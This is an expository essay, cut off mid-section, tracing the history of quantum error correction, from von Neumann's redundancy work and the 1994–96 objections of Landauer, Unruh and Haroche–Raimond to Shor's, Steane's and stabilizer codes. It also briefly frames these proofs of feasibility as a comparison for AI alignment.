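# Quantum error correction and the threshold theorem as proofs of feasibility, and what they suggest for AI alignment

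## Qubits, noise and what a proof of feasibility is

Quantum error correction is a set of methods for protecting information in a quantum computer from noise. The threshold theorem builds on those methods, and several groups proved versions of it between 1996 and 1998. According to the theorem, if the hardware's error rate stays below some constant and the errors are not too strongly correlated, a quantum computation can run for any length of time with modestly more qubits and operations. When the mathematician Peter Shor found a striking use for quantum computers in 1994, many physicists expected noise to prevent anyone from ever building a useful one. Within about four years, the debate had largely shifted to how good the hardware would have to be, although nobody had hardware that came close. A mathematical case that a technology can exist rarely comes so far in advance of the engineering.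 That makes the episode a natural comparison for AI alignment, a younger field in which people still dispute whether the goal is achievable.

### Qubits, gates and decoherence

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, such as the spin of an electron or the polarisation of a photon. Quantum mechanics allows it to be in a weighted combination of the two:

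a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Physicists call the combination a superposition and the complex numbers a and b its amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², without revealing a or b. It also leaves the qubit in whichever state came up, so the original amplitudes are lost.

Two qubits can be in a joint state such as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, in which neither has a definite state of its own. If measuring one gives 0, measuring the other will also give 0. This entanglement is why quantum systems are so hard to describe classically. A general state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes. Preskill (2021) points out in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that 300 qubits would need about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, too many to write down even using every atom in the visible universe.

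A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits. The X gate swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the Z gate flips the sign of b. The Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The controlled-NOT gate flips a second qubit if the first is 1. Starting from |00⟩, applying a Hadamard to the first qubit and then a controlled-NOT to both produces the entangled pair above.

Superposition alone gives little advantage. A quantum computer can apply a function to a superposition of every possible input at once, but a measurement then returns only one random input with its answer. A classical computer could do the same by picking an input at random and evaluating the function. The advantage comes from interference. For example, applying the Hadamard gate twice to |0⟩ gives |0⟩ back with certainty, because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel. Quantum algorithms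 arrange a great many such cancellations so that a measurement is unlikely to return a wrong answer.

Suppose that between the two Hadamard gates a stray photon bounces off the qubit and carries away a record of whether it was 0 or 1. This has the same effect as a measurement, so the second Hadamard no longer cancels anything and the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is an example of decoherence, the loss of a quantum state's phase relations (the relative signs and angles of its amplitudes) through unwanted interaction with its surroundings. Brun (2019), in *Quantum Error Correction*, distinguishes two processes in decoherence. Random outside influences push the system off course, and information about the system leaks out. Complete isolation would not solve the problem, because the interactions that let an experimenter control a qubit also let the environment disturb it.

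### Why anyone wanted such a machine

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product seems to be very hard for an ordinary computer. RSA, one of the main systems of public-key encryption on the internet, depends on that difficulty. In 1994 Shor proved that a quantum computer could do the factoring efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a power of the number of digits. The algorithm converts factoring into finding the period of a repeating sequence, then uses interference to make the period show up in a measurement. A large enough working quantum computer would therefore break RSA.

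The proof assumed that the machine ran perfectly. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls the main objection, which the physicist Rolf Landauer had raised by May 1994. Without some way of tolerating faults, a computation of N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N, and N might be a billion.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers had met noise before and had a cure for it. The simplest version is the three-bit repetition code: store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and read the result by majority vote. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong only when two or three bits flip, which happens with probability

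3p²(1 − p) + p³ < 3p².

An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. De Wolf (2011) shows in *Quantum Computing* that if each of the three bits is itself stored as three bits, and so on for k levels, 3ᵏ physical bits bring the error rate down to at most ⅓(3p)^(2ᵏ). With a physical error rate p of 1%, three levels use 27 bits and leave an error rate below 3 in 10¹³. The number of bits grows exponentially with k, but the error rate falls doubly exponentially, which makes error correction worth the extra bits. If p is above one half, however, voting increases the error rate.

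This calculation assumes that the voting itself is free of errors. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in lectures he gave in January 1952 and published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had noticed that brains carry out long chains of computation reliably although their components are noisy. This may have suggested to him that computation could be reliable even when the voting is noisy too.

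Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs but malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When the outputs of such gates feed into further gates of the same kind, the formula applies again at each stage. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a fixed level a little above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a steady error of roughly 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts to one half whatever its starting value, and the output no longer depends on the input. The value 1/6 is a threshold, an error rate below which redundancy helps and above which it is useless.

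That argument covers an idealised chain of votes. To turn an arbitrary circuit into a reliable one, von Neumann's rigorous construction needed ε below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of components for every additional step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components. The final answer also could not be more reliable than the last gate.

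Von Neumann avoided both difficulties with a different design, which replaced every wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counted as carrying a 1 if at least 93% of its wires did, and a 0 if at most 7% did. Additional gates, fed by wires in shuffled order, brought each bundle back towards agreement before its errors could accumulate. In his worked example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes is built from parts that fail once in 200 operations, and is meant to run for eight hours between errors, or one error in about 10¹³ operations. This requires N to be about 14,000, so the machine would need at least 35 million tubes. Making the bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable, but von Neumann still judged the technique "impractical for present technologies".

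He also acknowledged that his noise model was unrealistic. In his calculation, every component has the same fixed chance of failing, whatever its inputs and history, and he did not address the harder case. The wires are shuffled because correlated errors can amplify instead of cancelling.

### Why the cure seemed not to carry over

Both methods copy information and compare the copies. Quantum mechanics appears to forbid copying and comparing, and qubits have a further difficulty that ordinary bits do not.

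The no-cloning theorem says that no operation can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof takes a few lines. Operations on quantum states are linear, which means that what they do to |0⟩ and |1⟩ fixes what they do to every superposition. Suppose a machine copies the two basis states correctly, turning |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Given a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, it must then produce

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

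Two real copies would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which is

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The two expressions agree only if a or b is zero, that is, only if the qubit was an ordinary bit all along.

Shor lists the classical ways of handling errors that the no-cloning theorem seemed to rule out. An engineer with an unreliable classical computer can periodically save the state of the computation and return to the last good save, but saving requires copying the state. Codes like the repetition code also seem to need copies, as does running several machines side by side. If four of five machines are right, repairing the fifth means making another copy of the correct state.

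Measurement was the other problem. A majority vote requires reading the bits, but measuring the qubits of a|000⟩ + b|111⟩ one by one forces them all into 000 or all into 111. This destroys a and b, the information the code is meant to protect from noise.

A classical bit can go wrong in only one way, by flipping, but a qubit can also undergo a small unwanted rotation of any size. For instance, an error might leave |0⟩ alone and multiply |1⟩ by a phase e^(iφ). Suppose every gate adds a phase of a thousandth of a radian in the same direction. Each step barely changes the state, but after about 3,100 steps the phase has reached π and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 has become (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, which a measurement can distinguish from the original with certainty. A classical circuit keeps small errors from accumulating by restoring each voltage to the nearer of two values. A qubit has a continuous range of valid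 states, so there seemed to be nothing to restore it to. According to *Approaches to Quantum Error Correction*, it was unclear before 1995 "if and how" correction could work.

All three facts are true, but they don't imply that error correction is impossible, as some had inferred. Shor's nine-qubit code, published in 1995, showed that the inference was wrong.

### Four meanings of "feasible"

A feasibility result proves that something can be done under stated conditions, but it need not show how to do it efficiently. An impossibility result, such as the no-cloning theorem, proves that something cannot be done under stated conditions. Two such results can both be true when their conditions differ, so it helps to read the conditions before the conclusion.

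People who call a technology feasible may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim of feasibility is that no known law of physics forbids the thing. A large quantum computer had roughly this status in 1994, though the no-cloning theorem made some people doubt even that.

A stronger claim is that it is possible under stated assumptions, which is what a feasibility result shows. Von Neumann's result is a good example. It shows that for any chosen error rate, there is a circuit that achieves it, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and independently of one another. If real parts fail together, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to them.

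Measurements must determine whether this is possible with known hardware. The theorem specifies what to measure and the value it has to reach. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rates of today's physical qubits at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Large computations may need 1 in a billion or better. That gap of five or six orders of magnitude would look hopeless without the theorem, which lets us compare physical error rates with the threshold instead. For the surface code, a widely studied scheme, the threshold is somewhere between 0.1% and 1%.

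The last claim is that the scheme is practical to build. The surface code can take 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits to make one reliable logical qubit, so a computation that needs a thousand logical qubits could need millions of physical ones. Spencer and colleagues consider that out of reach for current devices, although newer codes need a good deal fewer. Von Neumann's design was also impractical because it needed too many parts, in its case 35 million tubes.

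A technology can be shown to be feasible in principle long before it is useful in practice. Preskill says physicists understood by the end of 1996 that quantum computing could scale up "at least in principle", but in 2021 he thought its transformative effect on society might still be a few decades away. Von Neumann's case adds a further warning, because his proof was correct but classical computers became dependable mostly by another route. *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2009) notes that they store each bit in a large number of electrons, so one going astray hardly matters.

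AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Much of the argument about alignment resembles the argument about quantum computers in 1995, with some people seeing the difficulties as engineering problems and others seeing them as fundamental. The comparison raises the question of whether anyone has proved, or could prove, that a capable AI system will reliably do what its developers intend under conditions that engineers could check, even if the system would take absurd resources to build. Whether such a proof would settle much depends on how far the proofs about quantum error correction changed minds about quantum computing.

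## The case against quantum computers, 1994–1996

Shor found his factoring algorithm in April 1994, and in mid-May the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani presented it at a conference at the Santa Fe Institute. Shor recalls that Landauer raised his objection about faults there. Landauer worked at IBM and had criticised designs for quantum computers for years. The same conference prompted William Unruh, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, to work out how long a quantum memory could survive contact with its surroundings. Over the next two years other physicists quantified both problems, and most of their estimates were discouraging.

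### Unruh's heat bath

In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (June 1994), Unruh considered the simplest case he could, a memory of L qubits that only has to hold its state while the computation runs. He left out the disturbance from the computing itself, which he expected to make matters worse. Each qubit is in contact with its own heat bath, a large system at temperature T that he modelled as a field of waves. The contact never flips a qubit between 0 and 1, but the bath's state gradually comes to depend on which value the qubit has. This weakens the phase relation between |0⟩ and |1⟩ by a factor J, which falls from 1 towards 0.

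How fast J falls depends on the thermal time scale, ħ/kT, where ħ and k are the constants of Planck and Boltzmann. If ε is the strength of the contact and t the time, then up to constant factors

−ln J ≈ ε² ln t, for times shorter than ħ/kT,

−ln J ≈ ε² T t, for times longer than ħ/kT.

Early on, the damage comes from fluctuations that the bath would have even at absolute zero, and it builds up slowly. Later heat takes over and the loss grows in proportion to time. (This holds for the most familiar kind of coupling. For some others Unruh found that the loss levels off.)

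A quantum algorithm typically puts the memory into an equal superposition of all 2ᴸ numbers it can hold. The probability that the whole superposition is still intact is then

((1 + J)/2)ᴸ ≈ e^(−L(1 − J)/2).

Suppose the running time grows as L². If the run finishes within the thermal time, the exponent grows roughly as ε² L ln L, so reducing ε² a thousandfold through better insulation allows L to be several hundred times larger. If the run takes longer than that, the exponent grows as ε² L³, and the same reduction makes L only ten times larger. Better insulation therefore helps very little past the thermal time, which is why Unruh called that time a "(weak) limit" on the length of a quantum computation.

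His example was a 1,000-bit number, which would take at least a million steps to factor. He put the thermal time at 1 kelvin at about a billionth of a second, so the computer would have to run at the frequency of light to finish in that time. His estimate favored the computer, since ħ/kT at 1 kelvin is closer to 8 × 10⁻¹² seconds.

Unruh showed that repeating the program until one run happened to stay coherent would take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with L, which eliminates the advantage over an ordinary computer. A successful run would be easy to recognise, because a proposed factor can be checked by multiplication.

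In *Quantum Computers, Factoring and Decoherence* (1995), Chuang, Laflamme and colleagues, including Shor, relied more heavily on the fact that answers are easy to check. They thought critics were holding quantum computers to a classical standard, on which a computer is useful only if it is almost always right. A noisy machine could still be useful if the interference pattern showed through the noise often enough. They estimated that factoring a number N stays efficient while each operation loses less than about 1/(ln N)² of the coherence. A loss of one part in a million would allow numbers of a few hundred decimal digits. This loosened the requirement, but larger numbers still needed ever better hardware. They also granted that error correction "may be very difficult to accomplish quantum mechanically".

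### Landauer and the return to analogue computing

Landauer's objection was older than Shor's algorithm and would have applied even to a perfectly isolated computer. His 1989 paper, *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?*, criticized a different idea, switches that would steer electrons by quantum interference. Such a switch works only when the incoming signal and the switch's own dimensions have particular values. Landauer wrote that good switches are more like a door or a tap, where any large enough push gives the desired result and the handle needs no precise adjustment.

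Real machinery has imperfections, so a computer must "continually restandardize" its signals, as he put it, the way a classical circuit restores its voltages. Restandardizing turns many slightly different inputs into the same output. A system that exchanges no heat with its surroundings cannot do this, because its laws of motion never merge different states into one. A transistor can, because it passes the differences into the environment as heat.

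The quantum computers theorists had described had no such way to remove errors. Their gates were all reversible, and a reversible quantum gate leaves any two states exactly as distinguishable as they were before. If a faulty gate puts the machine in a slightly wrong state, perfect gates afterwards leave the error the same size, and the next faulty gate adds to it.

*Quantum Information is Physical* (DiVincenzo and Loss, 1997) gives the fullest account of Landauer's comparison between quantum and analogue computers. An analogue computer might represent a number by a voltage that can take any value in a range. Because every value is valid, nothing distinguishes a correct voltage from one that noise has shifted, and the calculation starts to drift at once. A qubit also has a continuous range of valid states, so it seemed to have the same defect. Landauer pictured digital computation as a ball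 rolling along a track between high walls that keep pushing it back to the middle, and he could find nothing in any of the quantum proposals that would correct errors in this way.

Landauer (1991), in *Information Is Physical*, examined a design by the physicist Richard Feynman in which the computation moves forward through a chain of states much as an electron wave moves through a crystal. If the energy of each state depends slightly on its pattern of bits, these irregularities reflect part of the wave, and the chance of reaching the end of the chain falls exponentially with its length, an effect physicists call localization. He concluded that coherent quantum computation "may be unachievable in practice". When Shor's result brought new people into the field, Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, remarked that they had described a Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that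 fixes how a quantum system evolves, but no apparatus. They also had not asked what would happen if the real device's Hamiltonian differed a little from the intended one.

If every gate errs in the same direction, a computation of N steps needs an accuracy of about 1/N in each step. For a billion gates, that is one part in a billion, which Shor says experimental physicists regarded as absolutely impossible. Errors of random sign would partly cancel and grow only as √N, so an accuracy of about one part in 30,000 would be enough. But a laser pulse that is slightly too long tends to be too long every time, so its errors add up.

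In a December 1995 paper, which Preskill quotes in his slides *How Peter Shor Changed Physics*, Landauer still warned that "small errors will accumulate and cause the computation to go off track". Physics Today's *Quantum information is exciting and important* (2021) reports that he also suggested papers on quantum computing carry a disclaimer that the proposal relied on speculative technology, did not allow for every source of noise and manufacturing error, and "probably will not work".

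### A relaxation time of a year

People trying to build quantum computers also thought that using them for factoring was a long way off. DiVincenzo, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, surveyed the field for *Science* in October 1995. *Quantum Computation article* (1995), a mailing-list post from that month, quotes his view that even thinking about a procedure with millions of operations on thousands of qubits "might be absurdly premature".

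The best-known attack came from two experimentalists in Paris whose own work with single atoms and microwave cavities was close to what a quantum gate required. Haroche and Raimond (1996), in *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?*, published their argument in the August issue of the magazine *Physics Today*. It rests on one ratio:

R = T/t,

where T is now the relaxation time of a single qubit, roughly how long it lasts before losing energy to its surroundings, and t is the time a gate takes. With Q qubits, the first relaxation event arrives after about T/Q. A run of G gates takes Gt. For the run to finish first, R has to be at least about Q × G.

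They began with what they called an absurdly modest task, factoring a four-bit number such as 15. This takes about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R must be about 400,000, which they considered very optimistic for the best systems of the day. For a 400-bit number, a hundred times longer, they assumed that R grows at least as the cube of the length, which gives 4 × 10¹¹. David Wineland's group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Boulder, Colorado, had recently demonstrated a gate on a trapped ion (a charged atom held in place by electric fields) that took about a tenth of a millisecond. At that speed, the relaxation time would have to be more than a year. This estimate was lenient, because if the number of qubits grows in proportion to the length and the number of gates grows as its cube, their product grows as the fourth power, and the relaxation time would have to be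 about a century.

Haroche and Raimond doubted that better technology would be enough, because in every system then known, t and T were tied together. In the ion-trap gate, the two states of the qubit are extremely stable, but the laser moves the ion between them by way of a third, short-lived state that the ion is supposed to visit only virtually. A stronger laser makes the gate faster, but it also makes the ion more likely to really enter the short-lived state and emit a photon, which destroys the coherence. They calculated that, whatever the laser power, R for such a gate cannot go much above the inverse cube of the fine structure constant, the number (about 1/137) that measures how strongly light and charged particles interact. This limit, roughly 3 × 10⁶, applies to every gate that uses ordinary optical transitions of this kind. The 400-bit problem needs an R more than 100,000 times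 as large. "If nothing is done to correct for decoherence", they wrote, the most that an optical quantum computer could hope to factor is a four-bit number. By their own scaling, the limit might be six or seven bits.

Other calculations from those years differ in the details. In *Realistic lower bounds for the factorization time of large numbers on a quantum computer*, Plenio and Knight (1995) had already worked through the link between gate speed and decay, and found that the running time in an ion trap would grow as the seventh or eighth power of the number's length, rather than the third power of earlier estimates. In one version of their calculation, factoring a four-bit number would take at least 259 seconds, using an atomic state that decays about 230 times more slowly than their comparison, the long-lived state of barium. Factoring a 400-bit number would take 10¹⁶ times longer, which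 is several times the age of the universe.

In April 1996, Hughes, James and colleagues objected in *Decoherence Bounds on Quantum Computation with Trapped Ions* that this analysis had used an unrealistic limit on laser power. Their own limits were 6 bits with mercury ions, 9 with calcium and 13 with barium. Ytterbium, which has a state with a calculated lifetime of 1,533 days, might in principle allow 438 bits, using about 2,200 ions and 45 billion laser pulses over some 100 hours. They did not claim that anyone could run such an experiment. Plenio and Knight followed in October with *Decoherence limits to quantum computation using trapped ions*, which took account of other atomic levels that the laser excites by accident. More laser power shortens the run but excites those levels more, and the two effects cancel. Very stable states are also very slow to drive, so in one scheme ytterbium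 would need 38 days to factor a four-bit number.

The figures range from 4 bits to 438, which is a reason to distrust any one of them. Still, nobody in this exchange offered a believable way to build a useful machine with better isolation alone.

### The doubt about watchdogs

By August 1996 the first quantum error-correcting codes were in print, and Haroche and Raimond grouped them under the name "watchdog" strategies. These strategies store each 0 or 1 in an entangled state of three or more qubits, detect any accident and undo it. Haroche and Raimond called the schemes ingenious and said that until very recently physicists would have thought them impossible.

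"Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?", a 1996 article by Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, argued that a large quantum computer might be the computer scientist's dream but was "the experimenter's nightmare". Nobody had yet prepared the entangled states that error correction required. Any detector that missed some errors would allow coherence to be lost, and the extra operations needed for checking and repair would introduce errors of their own. Unless someone discovered new physics, Haroche and Raimond expected error correction to become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates.

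The worry was reasonable, and others had noticed the same gap. Hughes and colleagues wrote that codes had not yet proved practical during a computation, mainly because nobody had analysed them with realistic errors in the operations. Plenio and Knight added that an ion can decay into a level outside the two that make up the qubit, and that a standard code cannot correct this error. However, Haroche and Raimond did not estimate how many errors a round of correction would add compared with how many it would remove. Their verdict on error correction was a judgement from experience, unlike the ratio R, which they calculated.

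### What each objection needed

Preskill (1998) lists two separate concerns. Small errors accumulate, as they do in an analogue machine, and entanglement is vulnerable to the environment. Either problem alone would ruin a quantum computer, since decoherence would occur even with perfect lasers, and gates could be imprecise even in a computer perfectly isolated from its environment.

The decoherence calculations assume that the original physical state must survive from the first gate to the last. At a tenth of a millisecond per gate, that means surviving for a year. If something repaired the damage every few gates, the qubits would only have to last comfortably from one repair to the next, and judging whether an R of three million was small would require knowing how good the repairs were. The calculations also depend on particular hardware. Plenio and Knight pointed out that microwave transitions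 decay far more slowly than optical ones, although the long wavelength makes it hard to address one ion at a time.

Landauer's argument assumes that no operation can distinguish a drifted state from the intended one. This follows if a computer uses every possible state of its qubits, because then no state can be a sign of error, but not if it uses only some of them. The argument from heat has a similar gap. Landauer himself wrote in 1991 that an ordinary computer can correct its errors and discard them by expending an amount of energy that depends on the error rate. Thermodynamics therefore allows correction if a computer expends enough energy, but the early quantum designs had no way to do this.

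Unruh, and Landauer in his early papers, could reasonably assume that errors would go uncorrected during a computation, because nobody knew how to correct them. DiVincenzo and Loss credit Landauer's challenge with prompting Shor and the physicist Andrew Steane to ask whether a quantum computer could restandardise its state after all.

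## The first quantum error-correcting codes

Shor submitted the first quantum error-correcting code for publication in May 1995, a year after Landauer raised his objection at Santa Fe. The code spreads the state of one qubit over nine entangled qubits so that no single qubit holds any of the information. Measurements can then compare the qubits without reading any of them. DiVincenzo, whose group at IBM was working on a related problem in teleportation, later called the work "revelatory", according to *Landmarks—Correcting Quantum Computer Errors* (2016), a history in the magazine *Physics*.

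### Catching a bit flip

Shor's code combines two smaller codes. One of them is the quantum version of the three-bit repetition code:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

The three qubits are in one entangled state. To make it, an experimenter takes two fresh qubits in the state |0⟩ and applies a controlled-NOT gate from the original qubit to each. This does not produce three copies of the original qubit, which the no-cloning theorem forbids.

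Suppose noise flips the first qubit, leaving a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. Reading the qubits one at a time would destroy a and b. But in both halves of the superposition the first qubit differs from the second, and the second matches the third. To test whether the first two match, the experimenter adds a spare qubit in the state |0⟩, called an ancilla, and applies two more controlled-NOT gates, so that each of the two qubits flips the ancilla if it is 1. If they match, the ancilla flips twice or not at all. Here it flips once, and the result is

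(a|100⟩ + b|011⟩)|1⟩.

The ancilla is 1 in both halves, so measuring it reveals that the qubits differ and leaves a and b alone. Physicists call this a parity measurement, and they call the outcomes of all a code's parity measurements its syndrome. With three qubits, two parities are enough to locate any single flip:

| Qubit flipped | Bit patterns in the state | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
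|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000 and 111 | match | match |
| 1 | 100 and 011 | differ | match |
| 2 | 010 and 101 | differ | differ |
| 3 | 001 and 110 | match | differ |

If two qubits flip, the syndrome is the same as if only the other one had flipped. The correction then flips that one too and leaves a|111⟩ + b|000⟩, with the amplitudes swapped. This happens exactly as often as a classical majority vote fails.

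Shor later found that the physicist Asher Peres had published this code in 1985. Peres could ignore phase errors because he wanted to run classical computations on quantum components, but these errors matter in a quantum computation. A Z gate on any of the three qubits turns a|000⟩ + b|111⟩ into a|000⟩ − b|111⟩ without changing either parity. The code makes this error three times as likely, since it can now occur on any of three qubits instead of one.

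### Turning phase flips into bit flips

Shor's way around this was the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ and |1⟩ into

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

A Z gate swaps |+⟩ and |−⟩, just as an X gate swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The repetition code therefore works against phase flips if it uses these states instead:

a|+++⟩ + b|−−−⟩.

Comparing the signs of neighbouring qubits now locates a phase flip, but the code no longer protects against bit flips. An X gate leaves |+⟩ unchanged and turns |−⟩ into −|−⟩, so a bit flip on any qubit reverses the sign of b, and no comparison of signs detects it.

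Shor got protection against both errors by nesting the codes. He encoded the qubit against phase flips, then encoded each of the three resulting qubits against bit flips. Every |+⟩ becomes (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 and every |−⟩ becomes (|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√2, so the encoded 0 and 1 are

|0_L⟩ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√8,

|1_L⟩ = (|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√8.

The syndrome consists of eight yes-or-no results. Six are parities, two within each triplet, and they locate a bit flip as before. The other two compare the middle triplet's sign with that of each neighbour. Flipping all three bits of |000⟩ + |111⟩ leaves it unchanged, while flipping all three bits of |000⟩ − |111⟩ multiplies it by −1. Flipping all six bits of two triplets therefore multiplies the state by +1 if their signs agree and by −1 if they differ. An ancilla can record that factor without recording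 either sign.

Suppose noise applies both a bit flip and a phase flip to qubit 5. The parities show that qubit 5 differs from qubits 4 and 6, and an X gate flips it back. The sign comparisons show that the middle triplet's sign differs from that of the other two, and a Z gate on any of its qubits repairs it. The syndrome does not identify which of the three qubits suffered the phase flip, but a phase flip on any of them has the same effect.

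An error can occur in any of the code's nine qubits, so the code is worthwhile only when errors are fairly rare. Brun calculates that it outperforms a single unencoded qubit when each qubit's chance of an error is below about 3.2%.

### Why a finite list of errors is enough

Complete flips are extreme errors. The small rotations that worried Landauer vary continuously in size, but a code does not need a separate remedy for each.

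Consider the rotation

cos θ I − i sin θ X, with θ = 0.1,

where I means leaving the qubit alone. If it strikes the first qubit of the bit-flip code, the state becomes

cos θ (a|000⟩ + b|111⟩) − i sin θ (a|100⟩ + b|011⟩).

One part of this superposition is undamaged and the other has a complete bit flip. The parity measurement distinguishes them, so it forces the state into one or the other. With probability cos² 0.1, about 99%, both parities match and the qubits are back in the state they had before the rotation. With probability sin² 0.1, about 1%, the syndrome indicates a flip of the first qubit, and an X gate restores the original state.

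The measurement used in these codes destroys only the superposition of "damaged" and "undamaged", and the superposition that holds the data survives. Measurement had looked like an obstacle to error correction because it destroys superpositions.

The same reasoning covers every possible error on one qubit. Any such error is a weighted sum of four operations: I, X, Z, and a combination of X and Z called Y. Shor's code can correct each one, and the syndrome measurement reduces the sum to one of them. Preskill's 1997 *Fault-tolerant quantum computation* describes error correction as a measurement that determines which of four possibilities occurred. This reduction to four cases, called the discretization of errors, gives a quantum computer the fixed values that Landauer's analogue machines lacked.

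Shor's nine-qubit code also corrects decoherence caused by a stray photon. If the photon records that a qubit is 0, it applies (I + Z)/2 to that qubit, which is an equal superposition of no error and a phase flip. Comparing the signs of the triplets leaves either no error or a phase flip, with equal probability. The original state is recoverable in both cases because the value of one physical qubit contains no information about the encoded qubit.

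### Seven qubits and two classical codes

The repetition code is the crudest classical code, and better ones had existed since about 1950. Shor and, independently, Steane at Oxford turned one of them, the Hamming code, into a quantum code. Steane (1995), in *Multiple Particle Interference and Quantum Error Correction*, arrived at it by studying interference among many particles.

The classical Hamming code stores four bits in seven and corrects any single flip. Its three parity checks cover bits 4, 5, 6 and 7; bits 2, 3, 6 and 7; and bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each check passes if its group contains an even number of 1s. The results of the checks, written in that order with 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, give the position of the flipped bit in binary. If bit 6 flips, for example, the results are 110, which is binary for 6.

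The quantum version encodes 0 as an equal superposition of eight of the Hamming code's sixteen valid strings:

|0_L⟩ = (|0000000⟩ + |1010101⟩ + |0110011⟩ + |1100110⟩ + |0001111⟩ + |1011010⟩ + |0111100⟩ + |1101001⟩)/√8.

The encoded 1 is the same expression with every bit flipped, which uses the other eight strings. All sixteen pass the three checks, so a bit flip shows up just as it does classically. Applying a Hadamard gate to all seven qubits produces states built from the same sixteen strings, so the same three checks, made on signs instead of bits, locate a phase flip. Checking for both kinds of error takes six measurements, compared with eight for Shor's code. Brun puts the seven-qubit code's break-even error rate at about 5.8%.

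The method works for many pairs of classical codes, with one handling bit flips and the other phase flips. Calderbank and Shor (1995), in *Good quantum error-correcting codes exist*, and Steane both found the general method, now called the Calderbank–Shor–Steane (CSS) construction. A sign check flips all the bits in its group, which must not change the result of any bit check. The result stays the same if the two groups share an even number of qubits, because flipping an even number of bits doesn't change their parity. The Hamming code meets this condition because any two different checks share two bits, and each check shares all four bits with itself.

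Protection in both directions costs storage. The Hamming code has room for four bits, but imposing it twice leaves room for only 4 + 4 − 7 = 1 qubit, as Spencer and colleagues calculate. Larger codes do much better. Calderbank and Shor proved that for large n there are codes that protect against arbitrary damage to any t of their n qubits and store about

n(1 − 2H(2t/n)) logical qubits, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

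If t is 1% of n, the data takes up about 72% of the qubits. The proof uses a counting argument to show that such codes exist, but it doesn't construct one.

### Stabilizers and the five-qubit code

Writing out codewords soon becomes unmanageable, since nine qubits already have 512 possible bit strings. Listing the checks takes far less space. Applying Z to two qubits leaves |00⟩ and |11⟩ unchanged and multiplies |01⟩ and |10⟩ by −1, so the string ZZI can stand for "compare the bits of qubits 1 and 2". The checks ZZI and IZZ then define the bit-flip code. In the nine-qubit code, XXXXXXIII compares the signs of the first two triplets.

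Operators like these are called stabilizers because they leave every correctly encoded state unchanged. Measuring one gives +1 when there is no error. X and Z anticommute, meaning that swapping their order on the same qubit flips the sign, so an error that anticommutes with a stabilizer on an odd number of qubits changes the stabilizer's result to −1. A code that stores k logical qubits in n physical ones needs n − k independent stabilizers, so Shor's code needs eight and Steane's needs six.

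Some operators change the encoded data without changing any check result. In Steane's code, flipping qubits 1, 2 and 3 turns an encoded 0 into an encoded 1, yet each check involves either none or two of those qubits, so every result stays at +1. No error on fewer than three qubits can do this, so the code has distance three. A code of distance d corrects arbitrary errors on up to (d − 1)/2 qubits.

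The theory of stabilizer codes came out of attempts to understand a still shorter code. Groups at Los Alamos and IBM had searched by computer and found two codes that store one qubit in five and correct any single error. The codes looked different but turned out to be equivalent. Shor computed the symmetry group of the five-qubit code and found that it had 5,160,960 elements, as many as a group that his colleague Neil Sloane had met in unrelated work. The groups were identical, and following up the connection led to the general theory. The physicist Daniel Gottesman developed the same theory at the same time. In *Quantum Error Correction Via Codes Over GF(4)*, Calderbank, Rains and colleagues reduced the search for stabilizer codes to a problem about classical codes with four symbols instead of two. Most codes in wide use today, including the surface code, are stabilizer codes.

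The Los Alamos group, Laflamme, Miquel and colleagues, in *Perfect Quantum Error Correction Code*, stressed that theirs was not a classical linear code in disguise. One version has the stabilizers

XZZXI, IXZZX, XIXZZ and ZXIXZ,

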